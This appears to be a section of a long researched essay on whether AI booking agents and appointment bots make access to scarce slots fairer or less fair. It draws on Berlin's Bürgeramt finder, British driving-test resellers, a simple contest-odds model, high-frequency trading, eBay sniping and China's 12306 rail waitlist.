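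The finder drew thousands of visitors in its first seven hours, before he learned that it broke the city website's rules and took it down. After months of emails, the city approved it on condition that it made one request every three minutes instead of every 30 seconds. The finder shared each result with everyone who had it open, so additional users didn't increase the number of requests.

At that rate, a user has between two and five minutes to act on a slot that stays open for five minutes. The finder plays a sound in a browser tab and leaves the booking to the user. All About Berlin's *Bürgeramt appointment finder* rules out ever adding automatic booking.

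Hundreds of people used the finder every day, and Bouliane promoted it among recent immigrants. Staff on the city's 115 phone line could sometimes find appointments when the website had none, but they spoke only German, which put newcomers at a disadvantage. The English-language finder gave newcomers another way to get an appointment. It was most useful to those who spent the day at a computer and could keep working until they heard the sound, which someone working as a kitchen porter, for example, would have missed.

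Bouliane was not sure that his tool was ethical. It created no new appointments, and he wrote that it made finding one harder for people who didn't use it. He pointed out that it was free to everyone and collected no personal data, while a startup had charged €45 for an appointment in 2015 and others later charged €50 for one at the immigration office.

Other people's bots also caused trouble for Bouliane's. Some people copied his code and made it check faster, and the city blocked them all. The city later blocked the hosting company they shared, according to Bouliane's *Bringing the Bürgeramt appointment finder back online*. City staff helped him find the cause. New anti-bot measures stopped the finder again from August 6 to September 29, 2025, according to posts by All About Berlin (2025). Users who relied on it would have had to go back to refreshing the page.

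The shortage at the citizens' offices has since eased. *Appointments at the Citizens' Bureau available within 14 days* (dpa, 2026) reported that the share of people who could get an appointment within 14 days rose from 48.5% in March 2023 to 100% in March 2026. Berlin had added 100 staff posts and four offices, and put more services online. The booking guide on All About Berlin no longer lists the finder, and newcomers can now register their address online. Unlike the finder, the added appointments helped people who had never heard of a bot.

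### What an AI agent adds

Bouliane and Ma could write their own software. The care worker probably can't, but The Globe and Mail got its high-demand booking easily, which suggests that she may no longer need to. Keiwan Wind told Isaacs that the experiment mattered because it showed how far the barrier to entry had fallen. A job that used to require considerable programming skill increasingly requires only a description of the task.

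One successful experiment doesn't give us a success rate. It would also be stronger evidence if a shift worker with an old phone had made the booking, rather than a newspaper running a test. But it does weaken the long-standing objection that only programmers can use bots.

Afar's test of AI agents went less well. The writer asked Google's Gemini agent, which came with a $20-a-month subscription, to find a nonstop flight from the Washington, D.C., area to Cancún on specific dates. The agent took 21 minutes and clicked through dozens of pages to find a $767 ticket. Google's ordinary AI search found one for $138 less in under ten seconds but left the booking to the writer. Muse found the same cheaper fare in three minutes and offered to book it.

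Comparing flights is harder than checking one clinic for one kind of appointment, so 21 minutes is a poor estimate of how long an agent would take to book a cancellation. An agent can start watching the night before, when its slowness doesn't matter. But if a slot stays open for only five minutes, an agent that needed 21 minutes to book it would always miss it, while one that needed three would get it if it noticed the opening within two minutes.

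The Gemini agent also stopped to ask for the traveler's details, then stopped again to ask for permission to go ahead. The writer was there to answer, but the care worker, on a late shift, might not have seen either message until she got home.

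## Who gets the bots, and who gets the better ones?

The equalization defense works only if people like the care worker get bots, and those bots are good enough to win slots. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these conditions. It defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number.

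### Access, quality and number

In this account, access requires that someone offer the agent where the user lives, and that the user be able to afford it, understand it and use it in a language they know. At its launch in September 2026, Muse was available only in the United States, so a night porter in Leeds couldn't get it. A porter in Chicago could install it for free but might not know that it books appointments. Sharp and colleagues also count the owners of websites and payment systems as gatekeepers. If a booking site blocks agents, as Resy threatens to, even a free agent can't book there.

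An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability, use of other software and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and the use of other software to matter most for inequality overall. Booking is probably different, because a clinic's form is simple, and once two agents can both complete it, the more intelligent one gains little. Speed decides who gets a slot when bookings open. Reliability may matter more for cancellations, because a bot that runs for six weeks but crashes on one night may miss the only suitable appointment.

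The number of bots matters because one person can run several at once, and extra bots help most where slots disappear fastest. Suppose a free bot checks a clinic's page every 15 minutes. It has a 33% chance of catching a slot that stays open for five minutes. Ten copies with staggered start times would together check every 90 seconds and catch every such slot, so an eleventh would add nothing. If slots last only two seconds, ten copies would raise the chance from 0.2% to 2.2%, and ten more would double that.

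Sharp and colleagues add that people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so a fault hurts them more. When Berlin's appointment finder stopped working for almost eight weeks in 2025, a user with free mornings could go back to refreshing the page, but a kitchen porter who relied on the finder could not.

### Who uses AI agents?

Most surveys cover chatbots, which answer questions, rather than agents, which act. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026, which found that 49% used chatbots. Use was higher among adults under 30 (66%) than among those 65 and over (23%), and higher among upper-income adults (66%) than among lower-income adults (41%).

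A survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 8% of people aged 85 or over.

As a rough calculation, if every American chatbot user had an equally good booking agent, people without one got nothing, and equal shares of each income group wanted the slot, an upper-income adult would be 66/41, or about 1.6, times as likely to get it as a lower-income adult. Bots would narrow the income gap in access only if booking by hand already favored upper-income people by more than that. Hughes estimated a 25% gap between the richest and poorest zip codes for river trips, well short of the 60% gap in this calculation, although zip codes hide many differences between individuals.

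Retired people often have time to book by hand, but they are among the least likely to use a chatbot. If booking came to depend on agents, younger people with jobs would get slots that now go to retired people. That might be a fair correction for restaurant tables, but it would be much harder to defend for clinic appointments, which older people tend to need more.

Low-income users aren't necessarily short of time, either. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used browsing records from American home computers and found that richer households were generally more likely to use ChatGPT. The lowest-income groups were an exception, probably because they include many students and recent graduates. A student may have little money but a free morning, so some low-income AI users are not the people the equalization defense is about.

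Gottfried and colleagues break down chatbot use by sex, race, age, income and party, but not by disability, caring duties or working hours, the differences that matter most here. A bot could clearly help someone who finds a booking form painful to complete, but these figures don't show how many disabled people have one.

Lack of interest, more than price, may keep people from using bots. Six in ten Americans who don't use chatbots gave it as a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. Some might change their minds if a chatbot could get them a doctor's appointment, but making an agent free won't by itself get everyone to use it.

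Far fewer people use agents than chatbots. AI Magazine (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which 84% of respondents had used AI in the previous six months, but only 16% had used systems that acted without human intervention. Nearly one in ten had let an agent buy something for them.

The best evidence on who uses AI agents comes from Perplexity, an AI company that sells one. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in agent that can make bookings and purchases. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity, and they had records from millions of desktop users between July and October 2025.

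People in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users, more than any other occupational group. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they made up over 70%. Many people in these fields work at a computer and could already keep a booking page open in another tab. Use was also higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling, though that is weak evidence about whether richer people within a country use the agent more than poorer people do.

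Comet also shows how price can give some people access months before others. Perplexity first offered it to subscribers paying $200 a month and to selected people on a waiting list. Subscribers paying $20 began to get access five weeks later, and everyone else could use it after twelve weeks. Users in the first group were twice as likely to try the agent as those who arrived when it became free to all, and on average gave it nine times as many tasks. The first users had more time to give it tasks, but they were presumably also keener to begin with, so early access explains only part of the difference.

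These figures are more than a year old and predate Muse, which runs on phones. A bus driver was unlikely to use a desktop browser at work. Still, the figures don't support the idea that agents reach people with inflexible jobs first.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) offers some reason to think the pattern could change. It used agent configurations on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare adoption across occupations. Whether current tools could handle an occupation's tasks explained about 44% of the variation in adoption, while wages and education together explained about 35%. If usefulness drives adoption, people who can't watch for slots have a good reason to get a booking bot. But people who post agent configurations on GitHub are a poor sample for predicting what carers will do.

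### What money buys

Bot-It, a service that books golf tee times, campsites and restaurant tables, charges for speed. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers on the Standard Plus plan have a 70% greater chance of booking a busy site because their bots get extra power when bookings are released. Bot-It gives no data for this claim. The 70% is a relative increase, so if an ordinary customer had a 10% chance, a Standard Plus customer would have a 17% chance.

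Customers can also upgrade to a bot that looks for cancellations every few minutes. Bot-It says this works 85% of the time on most golf courses, but doesn't say how long customers wait or how often they would have succeeded without it. On the Elite plan, staff set up and manage the bots, so customers pay to avoid learning how to use them.

Since February 2025, Bot-It has also charged $1.75 for each successful reservation. Even with the subscription cost still to add, that is much less than the $20 of pay the warehouse worker loses whenever she tries to book by hand. Paid software can make access cheaper for someone like her but still put her behind customers on better plans.

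Meta describes Muse's subscriptions as for people who want to do more, so paying may buy quantity more than speed. Free users may well be worse off if they want an agent to watch twenty restaurants, but perhaps not if they are trying to get one dermatology appointment.

People can also pay to get ahead of the bots. The Week's *It's not your imagination — restaurant reservations are becoming harder to get* describes how Resy, which American Express owns, keeps some tables for the company's Platinum cardholders and puts those cardholders at the front of waiting lists. A fast bot with an ordinary account can't book a table that Resy has set aside.

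Dorsia, a members' booking service for fashionable restaurants, charges between $200 and $25,000 a year. Valinsky reports in *The restaurant reservation wars show no signs of slowing down* that Dorsia has 30,000 paying members, who must also prepay a minimum amount for each booking. This prepayment can reach thousands of dollars, but it discourages no-shows and guarantees the restaurant some revenue.

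Where restaurants sell priority like this, access is unequal even without personal booking bots, because customers without the right card or membership are already competing for the tables that are left. A free bot might improve their chances of getting one of those tables, but not their chances of getting one reserved for people who pay.

### British driving tests

In Britain, people have started paying for help with the public booking system for driving tests. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) charges £62 for a weekday test. According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, a new week of tests opens at 6 a.m. every Monday, 24 weeks ahead, and earlier appointments can appear at any time.

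The average wait for a car driving test rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). Bots didn't create the shortage. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) estimated that the pandemic had prevented 1.1 million tests. The number of people passing the theory test had also risen by 43%, and DVSA couldn't recruit and keep enough examiners.

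Two kinds of business grew up around driving test bookings. Cancellation finders used bots to look for earlier tests that suited a particular learner. One of them, Driving Test Cancellations 4 All, advertised thousands of searches a day. Learners could accept a new date by replying to a notification, or let the service book it automatically. The automatic version was a personal booking bot for hire, and a learner who couldn't answer her phone at work would have needed it.

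Resellers, by contrast, booked with one learner's licence number, then swapped the slot to whoever paid for it. The number of swaps between learners rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Some swaps were legitimate, since an instructor might give a slot to the pupil who was most ready. But some learners had more than 100 swaps in their names, and third parties sometimes used details without the learners' knowledge.

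Auto Express' *Driving test booking rules shake-up* (2026) reports resale prices of up to £200. The National Audit Office found that some people had paid up to £500 in total, about eight times the official fee.

It is hard to say how many learners paid. When DVSA asked for evidence in December 2024, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered the question said they had used a third-party reseller. Respondents chose to take part and included parents, instructors and booking businesses, so the figure isn't an estimate for learners in general.

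In a separate DVSA survey of 11,480 learners in March 2025, 33% gave commuting as one of their main reasons for needing a licence, 31% a current or future job, and 35% family responsibilities. Many learners needed a licence for more than convenience. But the survey doesn't show whether the people who paid were those with work or family needs, or just those who could afford to.

Bots also made the booking website less reliable for learners who booked by hand. Daily web requests through DVSA's bot protection rose from about 10 million in September 2024 to about 50 million a year later, and the system became unstable at peak times. Bot developers got past one important new defense within a day. Some learners booked a test anywhere in the country and tried to move it later, which blocked slots for local people. Learners with tests at the Inverness centre in September 2025 lived an average of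 133 kilometres away.

DVSA tightened the rules in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | New terms for businesses that book on behalf of learners |
| July 2025 | Limit on swaps falls from 30 to 10 |
| 31 March 2026 | Learners can change a booking twice instead of six times |
| 12 May 2026 | Only learners can book and manage their own tests |
| 9 June 2026 | Learners can move a test only to one of the three nearest centres |

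Since May 2026, it has been illegal for anyone but the learner, even an instructor, to book the learner's driving test (DVSA, *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services*, 2026). DVSA's terms go further than the law. *New driving test booking rules* bans all bots and automated searching, which would include a script that a learner wrote for her own use. DVSA has suspended online booking for licence numbers 1,178 times after detecting unusual activity, though those learners can still book by phone.

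This stops a reseller from charging £200 for a £62 test. It also removes the alert that a learner who works shifts might have used to find an earlier date. She can still check the official site herself or arrange a direct swap with another learner, but both take time.

The early results were mixed. DVSA's *Listening learning changing my first update to driving instructors* (2026) reports that between the end of March and the end of July, its usual measure, the number of weeks until a week with at least 10% of its tests still available, fell from 22.1 to 20.7. Over the same period, the median time between booking and taking a test rose from 9.0 weeks to 11.1. DVSA had expected this rise because the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests had closed.

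The rise suggests that cancellation finders had been getting earlier dates for many people. The new limit on changes may explain part of the rise, because learners had fewer chances to move their tests. We can't tell from a national median whether the earlier dates had gone to shift workers or to people with more money, or who gets them now.

Waits kept falling after that. Jervis (2026), in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, attributes the drop to the roughly 2.16 million tests carried out over the previous year. As in Berlin, adding appointments eased the shortage.

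The driving test case supports the claim in the contest reply that money buys an advantage, even in a public service that charges everyone the same fee. It is weaker evidence against personal booking bots in particular, because much of the harm came from resale, and a cheap cancellation finder could have helped a learner who worked all day.

### Bargaining and racing

Sharp and colleagues also warn that when agents deal directly with one another, the user of the weaker agent could get a worse deal. They cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) on agents that negotiate consumer purchases. Something similar could happen with appointments and reservations, but a booking race differs from a negotiation in important ways.

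A small difference in ability between agents can matter much more in a race than in a negotiation. A weaker negotiating agent might pay $105 for a chair that a better one would have bought for $100, but its user still gets the chair. If an agent tries to book a clinic's last appointment a tenth of a second too late, its user gets nothing.

Negotiation and booking also require different abilities. A negotiator has to judge what the other side will accept and when to walk away, so a more intelligent model may have a lasting advantage. First-come-first-served booking depends mainly on speed, so a simple script on a fast connection could beat a far more intelligent agent that took three minutes to find the right button.

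Bargaining matters again if people can trade slots. Two learners who want to swap driving tests might each send an agent to arrange it, and the better agent might get its user the more convenient date. Unlike a race for a single slot, a swap can leave both learners better off.

### A free bot or a free morning?

The strongest answer to all this is that software can become cheap much faster than people can gain free time. A bus driver who can't get every Tuesday morning off can still install a free agent on her evening off and use it for months. Even if office workers have the agents today, that inequality may be easier to reduce than the inequality in free time it replaces.

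*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could give ordinary people help that is now mainly for the wealthy, such as brokers and personal assistants. An executive who wants a hard-to-get reservation can already ask an assistant to keep trying. If a free AI agent can do the same for a warehouse worker, the executive's better agent doesn't leave her worse off than before unless it starts taking slots she used to get.

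Sharp and colleagues also see forces that could narrow the gap. The price of running AI models has been falling, and basic agents may become good enough for most everyday tasks. Agents that understand ordinary language also require less technical skill, and use of ChatGPT, which takes typed requests, has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries. Still, they think broad access to basic systems is likely, with inequality continuing in the most valuable uses.

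For booking, a basic agent may be good enough while slots stay open for minutes, but not once faster bots take them within seconds.

One proposal, which Sharp and colleagues discuss as universal basic agency, is to guarantee everyone an agent. It treats access to an agent as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want from life. On this view, justice requires that everyone have an agent that works well enough to be useful, not just permission to buy one. Some people could still have better agents or more of them.

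Sharp and colleagues present this as a subject for research and leave the main choices open, including whether a government would provide a public agent or subsidize private ones, and how good the basic version should be. They warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition.

The proposal suits many tasks better than booking. A basic agent that fills in a benefits form is just as useful if a neighbor has a more expensive one, but when both agents are trying to book scarce slots, the neighbor's can make the basic one useless. To protect people competing for slots, a government would have to guarantee them an agent about as fast as the ones it competes against, or the booking office would have to limit every agent to the same number of attempts.

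A public agent would also need permission to use the site. DVSA, a public body, now forbids automated searching, and Berlin allowed Bouliane's finder only after months of emails. Some people, including many older ones, would still not use the agent and would need a phone line or someone to book for them.

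## What happens to the odds when everyone has a bot?

A free booking bot loses some of its value when other people buy faster ones. The loss depends on how much faster those bots are and how often the fastest bot gets the booking. A small model can show both effects.

Suppose one slot opens and 100 people want it. Each person has a speed weight, a number that stands for how quickly they can claim the slot. A person's chance of winning is their own weight divided by the total:

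p = w / (sum of all 100 weights)

Competing for a scarce booking works like a raffle in which faster people hold more tickets. A person's weight is their number of tickets, so someone with a weight of 2 is twice as likely to win as someone with a weight of 1, and someone with a weight of 0 can't win.

### From one bot to a hundred

When everyone books by hand, sixty people can watch for the slot and have a weight of 1. The other forty, including the care worker and the bus driver, are at work or asleep and have a weight of 0. Each watcher has a 1 in 60 chance, or 1.67%, of getting the slot, and the others have no chance.

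Now the care worker gets a bot with a weight of 20. The weights add up to 80, so her chance is 25%. Each watcher's chance falls to 1.25%, and the other 39 people still have none. She gains 25 percentage points, while each watcher loses less than half a point, which nobody would notice. The figures are almost the same if the bot goes instead to one of the watchers, such as an engineer, whose chance would rise from 1.67% to about 25%.

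If all 100 people get the same bot, each has a 1% chance. Whether the bot's weight is 20 or 2,000 doesn't matter, because the speed cancels out and the race becomes a lottery. The forty people who couldn't watch together have 40% of the chances, which matches their share of the group. The sixty watchers each lose two-fifths of the chance they had. So the equalization defense is right about equal bots. The care worker did much better when only she had a bot, and she has more to lose than anyone if everyone gets one.

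Suppose ten people buy better bots with a weight of 10, and the other ninety have basic ones with a weight of 1. The total weight is 190, so each of the ten has a 5.3% chance and each of the ninety has 0.53%. A bus driver with a basic bot is still better off than when she had no chance, but a former watcher with the same bot has lost more than two-thirds of the chance he had by hand.

In the last case, everyone keeps the same bots but the fastest always wins, with ties broken at random. The ten buyers each have a 10% chance and everyone else has none, including the bus driver, who also had none at the start. If all ten buyers used to be watchers, the other fifty watchers now have no chance either, so the contest shuts out ninety people instead of forty.

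| Situation | People with the best chance | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Booking by hand | 1.67% (60 watchers) | 0 (40 people) |
| One person who couldn't watch has a bot | 25% (that person) | 1.25% (60 watchers), 0 (39 people) |
| Everyone has the same bot | 1% (all 100) | |
| Ten have better bots | 5.3% (10 buyers) | 0.53% (90 people) |
| Ten have better bots, and the fastest always wins | 10% (10 buyers) | 0 (90 people) |

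According to the contest reply, the slots will go to people with better bots, and in the last two rows they do. But this is an objection on the bus driver's behalf only in the last row. In the row before it, where ten people have better odds, she is no worse off than she was booking by hand, though she could reasonably complain that she has half the chance an equal draw would give her.

The odds also depend on who buys the better bots. If all ten buyers are former watchers, the forty people who couldn't watch share 21% of the chances. If four of the buyers come from those forty, the group has 40% of the chances, the same as with equal bots, but the chances within the group are very unequal.

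### How decisive is a faster bot?

The last two rows of the table differ only in how much a given lead in speed is worth. Economists who study contests usually express this with an exponent, r:

p = wʳ / (sum of all the weights, each raised to the power r)

When r is 0, speed makes no difference and the contest is a lottery. When r is 1, the formula reduces to the one above. As r grows, the fastest bots come closer to winning every time. The next table compares the chances of a person with one of the ten better bots and a person with a basic one.

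| r | Ten bots are 10 times as fast | Ten bots are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% and 0.82% | 1.4% and 0.96% |
| 1 | 5.3% and 0.53% | 1.8% and 0.91% |
| 2 | 9.2% and 0.09% | 3.1% and 0.77% |
| 5 | 10% and almost 0 | 7.8% and 0.24% |

If the better bots are only twice as fast, basic users keep most of an equal chance until speed becomes very decisive (a high r). If the better bots are ten times as fast, basic users have almost no chance once r reaches 2.

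For cancellation slots, r is probably close to 1. If bots check a page at random moments, each bot's chance of being the first to see a new slot is its checks per hour divided by the total checks per hour of all the bots. This is the raffle formula, with checks per hour as the weights. A bot that checks every 15 minutes will sometimes see a slot before one that checks every minute.

At a scheduled release, every bot can be set to the release time in advance, so checking more often gains nothing and the fastest response wins. Random network delays then strongly affect which request arrives first. Suppose two bots send their requests 5 milliseconds apart, and each request takes a random time of up to 50 milliseconds to arrive. The earlier bot wins only about 60% of the time. With a lead of more than 50 milliseconds, it would always win. A person who needs two seconds to click would lose to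 both bots.

Having a bot may well matter far more to someone's chance of getting a booking than how good the bot is. In that case, a free bot would be nearly as useful as a paid one, and people without a bot would be shut out.

Trying for more slots improves a slow bot's odds only if the fastest bot sometimes loses or the fast users stop once they get a slot. With a 0.53% chance at each slot, a basic bot has about a 10% chance of getting at least one of 20 slots, compared with 66% for a better bot. If the fastest bot always wins and its user keeps booking, a slower bot has no better chance after 20 tries than after one. A learner who passes her driving test stops looking, so after ten slots the ten fast bots might be gone. But people who like a restaurant come back, as Diogo Mónica did about 15 times, so their bots may keep competing.

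### Paying more for the same odds

So far the weights have been fixed, but in practice people can buy speed. The standard way to analyze this is a contest model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a person's weight is the amount they spend.

Say the slot is worth V dollars to each of n people. Someone who spends x, when everyone together spends X, wins with probability x/X and expects to gain Vx/X − x. It pays to spend another dollar as long as that dollar raises the chance of winning by enough to be worth more than a dollar. The extra chance per dollar is (X − x)/X², so people stop when V(X − x)/X² = 1. If everyone spends the same amount, X is nx, and the equation gives

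x = V(n − 1)/n²

If 100 equal rivals compete for a slot worth $50, each spends $50 × 99/10,000, or 49.5 cents, for a total of $49.50. Each still has a 1% chance of getting the slot. That chance would have been worth 50 cents in a free draw, but after the spending it is worth only half a cent.

Anyone who stops paying for a bot while the others keep theirs has almost no chance of getting a slot. If all 100 people agreed to stop paying, each would have the same odds as before and keep their money.

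The loss resembles the one in Barzel's queue, except that time spent waiting is lost entirely, whereas some of the $49.50 becomes a software company's profit. The spending also depends on how decisive speed is. At r = 0.5, each person spends half as much. If a free bot is as good as any other, nobody has a reason to spend anything.

Differences in wealth affect the odds of getting an appointment as well as the cost. Suppose two people need the same appointment equally badly, but one would pay up to $100 for it and the other, who is poorer, only $50. In this model they spend about $22 and $11, and the richer person wins two times out of three despite having no greater need. That advantage is smaller than in an auction, which the richer person would always win.

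### Stock traders with nearly equal machines

Stock trading shows what can happen when everyone in a contest has good software and winning is worth a lot. Budish, Cramton and Shim set out the theory in 2015. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process requests one at a time. When a price changes in Chicago, many trading firms see at once that some offers elsewhere are out of date, and they race to trade on those offers before the sellers withdraw them. Even if every firm has identical technology, the exchange has to process one firm's message first, and that firm gets the profit. So each firm has a reason to become slightly faster.

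Trading data doesn't normally show who lost these races, just as booking records don't show who failed to get a campsite. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. A booking office could learn a lot about the competition for its slots by studying failed requests too.

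Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day, about one a minute, for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six won 82%.

This is close to the case in which the fastest always wins. The three leading firms also accounted for about 66% of the losses, so even they were not guaranteed to win any particular race, and firms outside the top six still won 18% of races. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly later than the first losing one because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

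The average race was worth only about £2, but there were so many that Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year. That money pays for microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next door to exchanges. Over about a decade, firms went from measuring their lead in thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. Other investors bear part of the cost, roughly £50 on every £1 million of trading.

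A trading firm can spread the cost of a faster connection over hundreds of thousands of races to trade first, while a patient may need only one dermatology appointment this year. Most individuals therefore seem unlikely to do what Mónica joked about and move a server closer to the booking site's.

A race for speed could develop among the companies that run bots for individuals. If a company makes a million bookings a year and spends $1 million on faster connections, the cost is $1 per booking. Rival companies would then have to match its speed or lose customers. A few firms would be racing each other, and each person's odds would depend mainly on which firm they had signed up with. That might be fairer than a race between individuals, if each company gave its free and paying users the same speed.

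### Last-second bids on eBay

Ordinary people have been able to use eBay sniping services, which Schneier compared with Cartdash, for more than twenty years. These services bid in the last few seconds of an auction, when rivals have no time to respond. As Hakimov and colleagues explain, sniping software acts as close to a deadline as possible, while booking software acts as soon as possible after a slot appears.

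Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, tested how much sniping, or bidding in the last seconds of an auction, helps a bidder. They bid in 566 auctions for new film DVDs. In about half they bid on the first day, and in the others a paid service placed the same bid within the last five seconds. The late bids won 52.6% of the time and the early ones 47.6%. After allowing for differences between the auctions, they found that sniping was worth an extra 18 cents, slightly more than 1% of the average value they had set for a DVD.

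Ely and Hossain found that bidding early has two effects that nearly cancel out. It provokes people who raise their bids whenever someone outbids them, which pushes up the price. But it also warns other buyers that they will have competition, and some of them go to another auction for the same film. In *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay*, Gray and Reiley (2013) compared pairs of nearly identical auctions and also found a small benefit to bidding late, but they had too few auctions to rule out chance.

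Widely available bots don't always decide who wins. On eBay, the highest bid wins no matter how late it arrives. A buyer can also enter her maximum on the first day, and eBay will raise her bid only as far as needed. This gives every buyer the equivalent of a free bot, so a paid one adds little. A first-come-first-served booking site has no such feature and no bidding, so we can't expect the advantage of software there to be as small as the 18 cents on eBay.

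Even on eBay, though, people without the software react badly to losing. Backus, Blake and colleagues (*Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, 2015) found that new buyers who lost to a last-moment bid were between 4% and 18% less likely to come back. Someone outbid on a DVD can shop elsewhere, but a patient who gives up on a clinic's booking page may go without treatment, and the clinic will see one fewer person competing for its appointments.

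### Chinese rail tickets

The Chinese railway has dealt with ticket software on a much larger scale. It sells tickets through its official website and app, 12306, and popular trains can sell out in under a second. According to the Xinhua journalist 樊 (2026), a train usually has no more than 2,000 seats, and passengers may send tens of thousands of requests per second when tickets for a popular one go on sale.

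Companies responded by selling "acceleration". Asia Times describes a passenger who tried 14 times to book the same ticket through an app that charged her 30 yuan per attempt, or 420 yuan (about $60) in total. Another "high-speed" package on the same app cost 20 yuan and supposedly raised the success rate by 50%. The travel company Ctrip offered a 66-yuan package with a fiber-optic connection and staff who would watch for seats around the clock. At least 56 platforms offered similar packages.

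The 66-yuan package illustrates the contest reply well. If every passenger buys it, the companies collect 66 yuan from each of them, but the train still has the same number of seats. A critic quoted in a 2017 Reuters report, carried by Tech Wire Asia, said that the software let buyers "cut in line" and left fewer tickets for people without it. One traveler wrote online that he couldn't see the difference between these apps and scalpers.

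In May 2019 the railway added a free waitlist, which China Daily's *National train ticket site adds waitlist function* (2019) describes. A passenger who finds a train sold out can choose other suitable trains and dates, pay in advance and stop checking for tickets. When someone returns a ticket or the railway adds seats, the system gives them to waiting passengers in the order they joined. By 2026, according to 樊, an order could include up to 60 combinations of train and date and stay open until 20 minutes before departure. The waitlist does the same job as a cancellation bot, but it works equally fast for every passenger.

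The waitlist also removed much of what the apps had been selling. As long as anyone is waiting for a ticket, returned tickets don't go back on open sale, so a bot that keeps refreshing the page won't find any. 环球网's *把免费候补包装成“付费特权” 所谓“抢票神器”要小心* (2026) reports that Beijing's market regulator fined one platform 500,000 yuan for misleading customers. The platform advertised a fast "dual-channel" service, but it logged in to the customer's own 12306 account and joined the free waitlist, and no package it sold could move the customer up the line.

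People still buy these packages. 中国网's *购票“加速包”或变减速器 12306提醒旅客* (2026) found them on sale for 20 to 55 yuan in October 2026. It quoted a railway researcher who warned that 12306 may slow down or refuse purchases it identifies as abnormal. The railway has an interest in discouraging its rivals, so its claim that their packages slow booking deserves some caution. Its account of the waitlist is more convincing, because it explains why speed can't help and the regulator reached the same conclusion.

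In the weeks before the autumn holidays of 2026, the railway put 7.117 million suspicious transactions in a slow queue and refused to issue 1.331 million tickets, according to 新华网's *铁路12306持续识别遏制恶意抢票行为 维护公平售票环境* (2026). The railway looks for accounts that often buy large numbers of tickets for other people, payment accounts that often pay for those tickets, and software that imitates a phone. The figures include both resellers and services that ordinary passengers had asked to book for them, and may include a few people who book for many elderly neighbors.

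Passengers on the waitlist no longer have to keep checking for tickets, but they are still ranked by when they joined, so a factory worker who joins at the end of her shift is behind everyone who joined in the first few seconds. The railway started to address this in December 2024 with a trial described in the Beijing government's *12306 China Railway Unveils New Features* (2024). Passengers could fill in their booking and pay in advance, and 12306 would submit the order for them automatically. If everyone used it, the result would be close to the case in which all 100 people have the same bot.

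The railway also makes some allowance for people who don't use the app. In 2026 it began taking phone bookings from passengers aged 60 or over. Its chief engineer told 环球网 (2026) that staff write down the caller's request and get back to them if there are tickets left.

More than 70% of waitlist orders succeed, according to 樊, and 51% of those are for short trips. But on the evening of April 30, 2026, demand for trains from Beijing to Zhengzhou was more than five times capacity, so fewer than one in five requests could have succeeded under any rule or with any software. The railway uses waitlist requests to decide where to add carriages and trains, and the extra seats improve the overall odds, which faster bots cannot do.

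### What the odds leave out

In the model, 100 people with identical bots competing for a single slot each have a 1% chance of getting it, the same as in a lottery. But the bots create far more traffic for the booking office than a lottery would. Sixty people who each check a page three times a day load it 180 times a day. A hundred bots load it 144,000 times a day if they check once a minute, and more than 1.7 million times if they check every five seconds, as TableSweep did.

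A shared tool avoids most of the waste. Berlin's appointment finder made only 480 requests a day for all its users together. People who run separate agents on their own phones have no reason to share requests like that. AsiaOne's *China warns online travel platforms against automated train ticket programmes* reports that Chinese regulators summoned seven travel platforms in April 2026 and warned them against mass automated buying that interferes with the official site. When a site slows down, people who book by hand are likely to suffer most, since a bot can keep retrying after each error.

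Bots also make it easy for people to book more than they need. A person who has to fill in every form will probably make one reservation, but a bot can hold three Friday tables until its user decides where to eat. This does little harm if users cancel promptly, but a table released the night before comes too late for anyone who has to arrange a babysitter or swap a shift.

Waitlists can attract the same behavior. IT之家's *为抢国庆火车票下 5 份候补花 1 万多元？* describes a woman who placed five waitlist orders for one holiday trip with three friends and had to pay more than 10,000 yuan in advance. The railway's customer service told Jimu News that extra orders don't improve the odds, and that passengers may owe refund fees if more than one succeeds. Paying in advance deters careless bookings, but it is hardest on people with little money to spare.

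The railway's newer reservation service uses a different deterrent. Passengers can request tickets 60 to 17 days ahead and pay only if a request succeeds. According to the Beijing government's *National Day Holiday Ahead! Tickets Can Be Reserved Now* (2026), anyone who fails to pay three times in a row within 30 days loses access for 90 days. The penalty applies to people who waste tickets, whether or not they used a bot, and doesn't affect passengers who pay on time.

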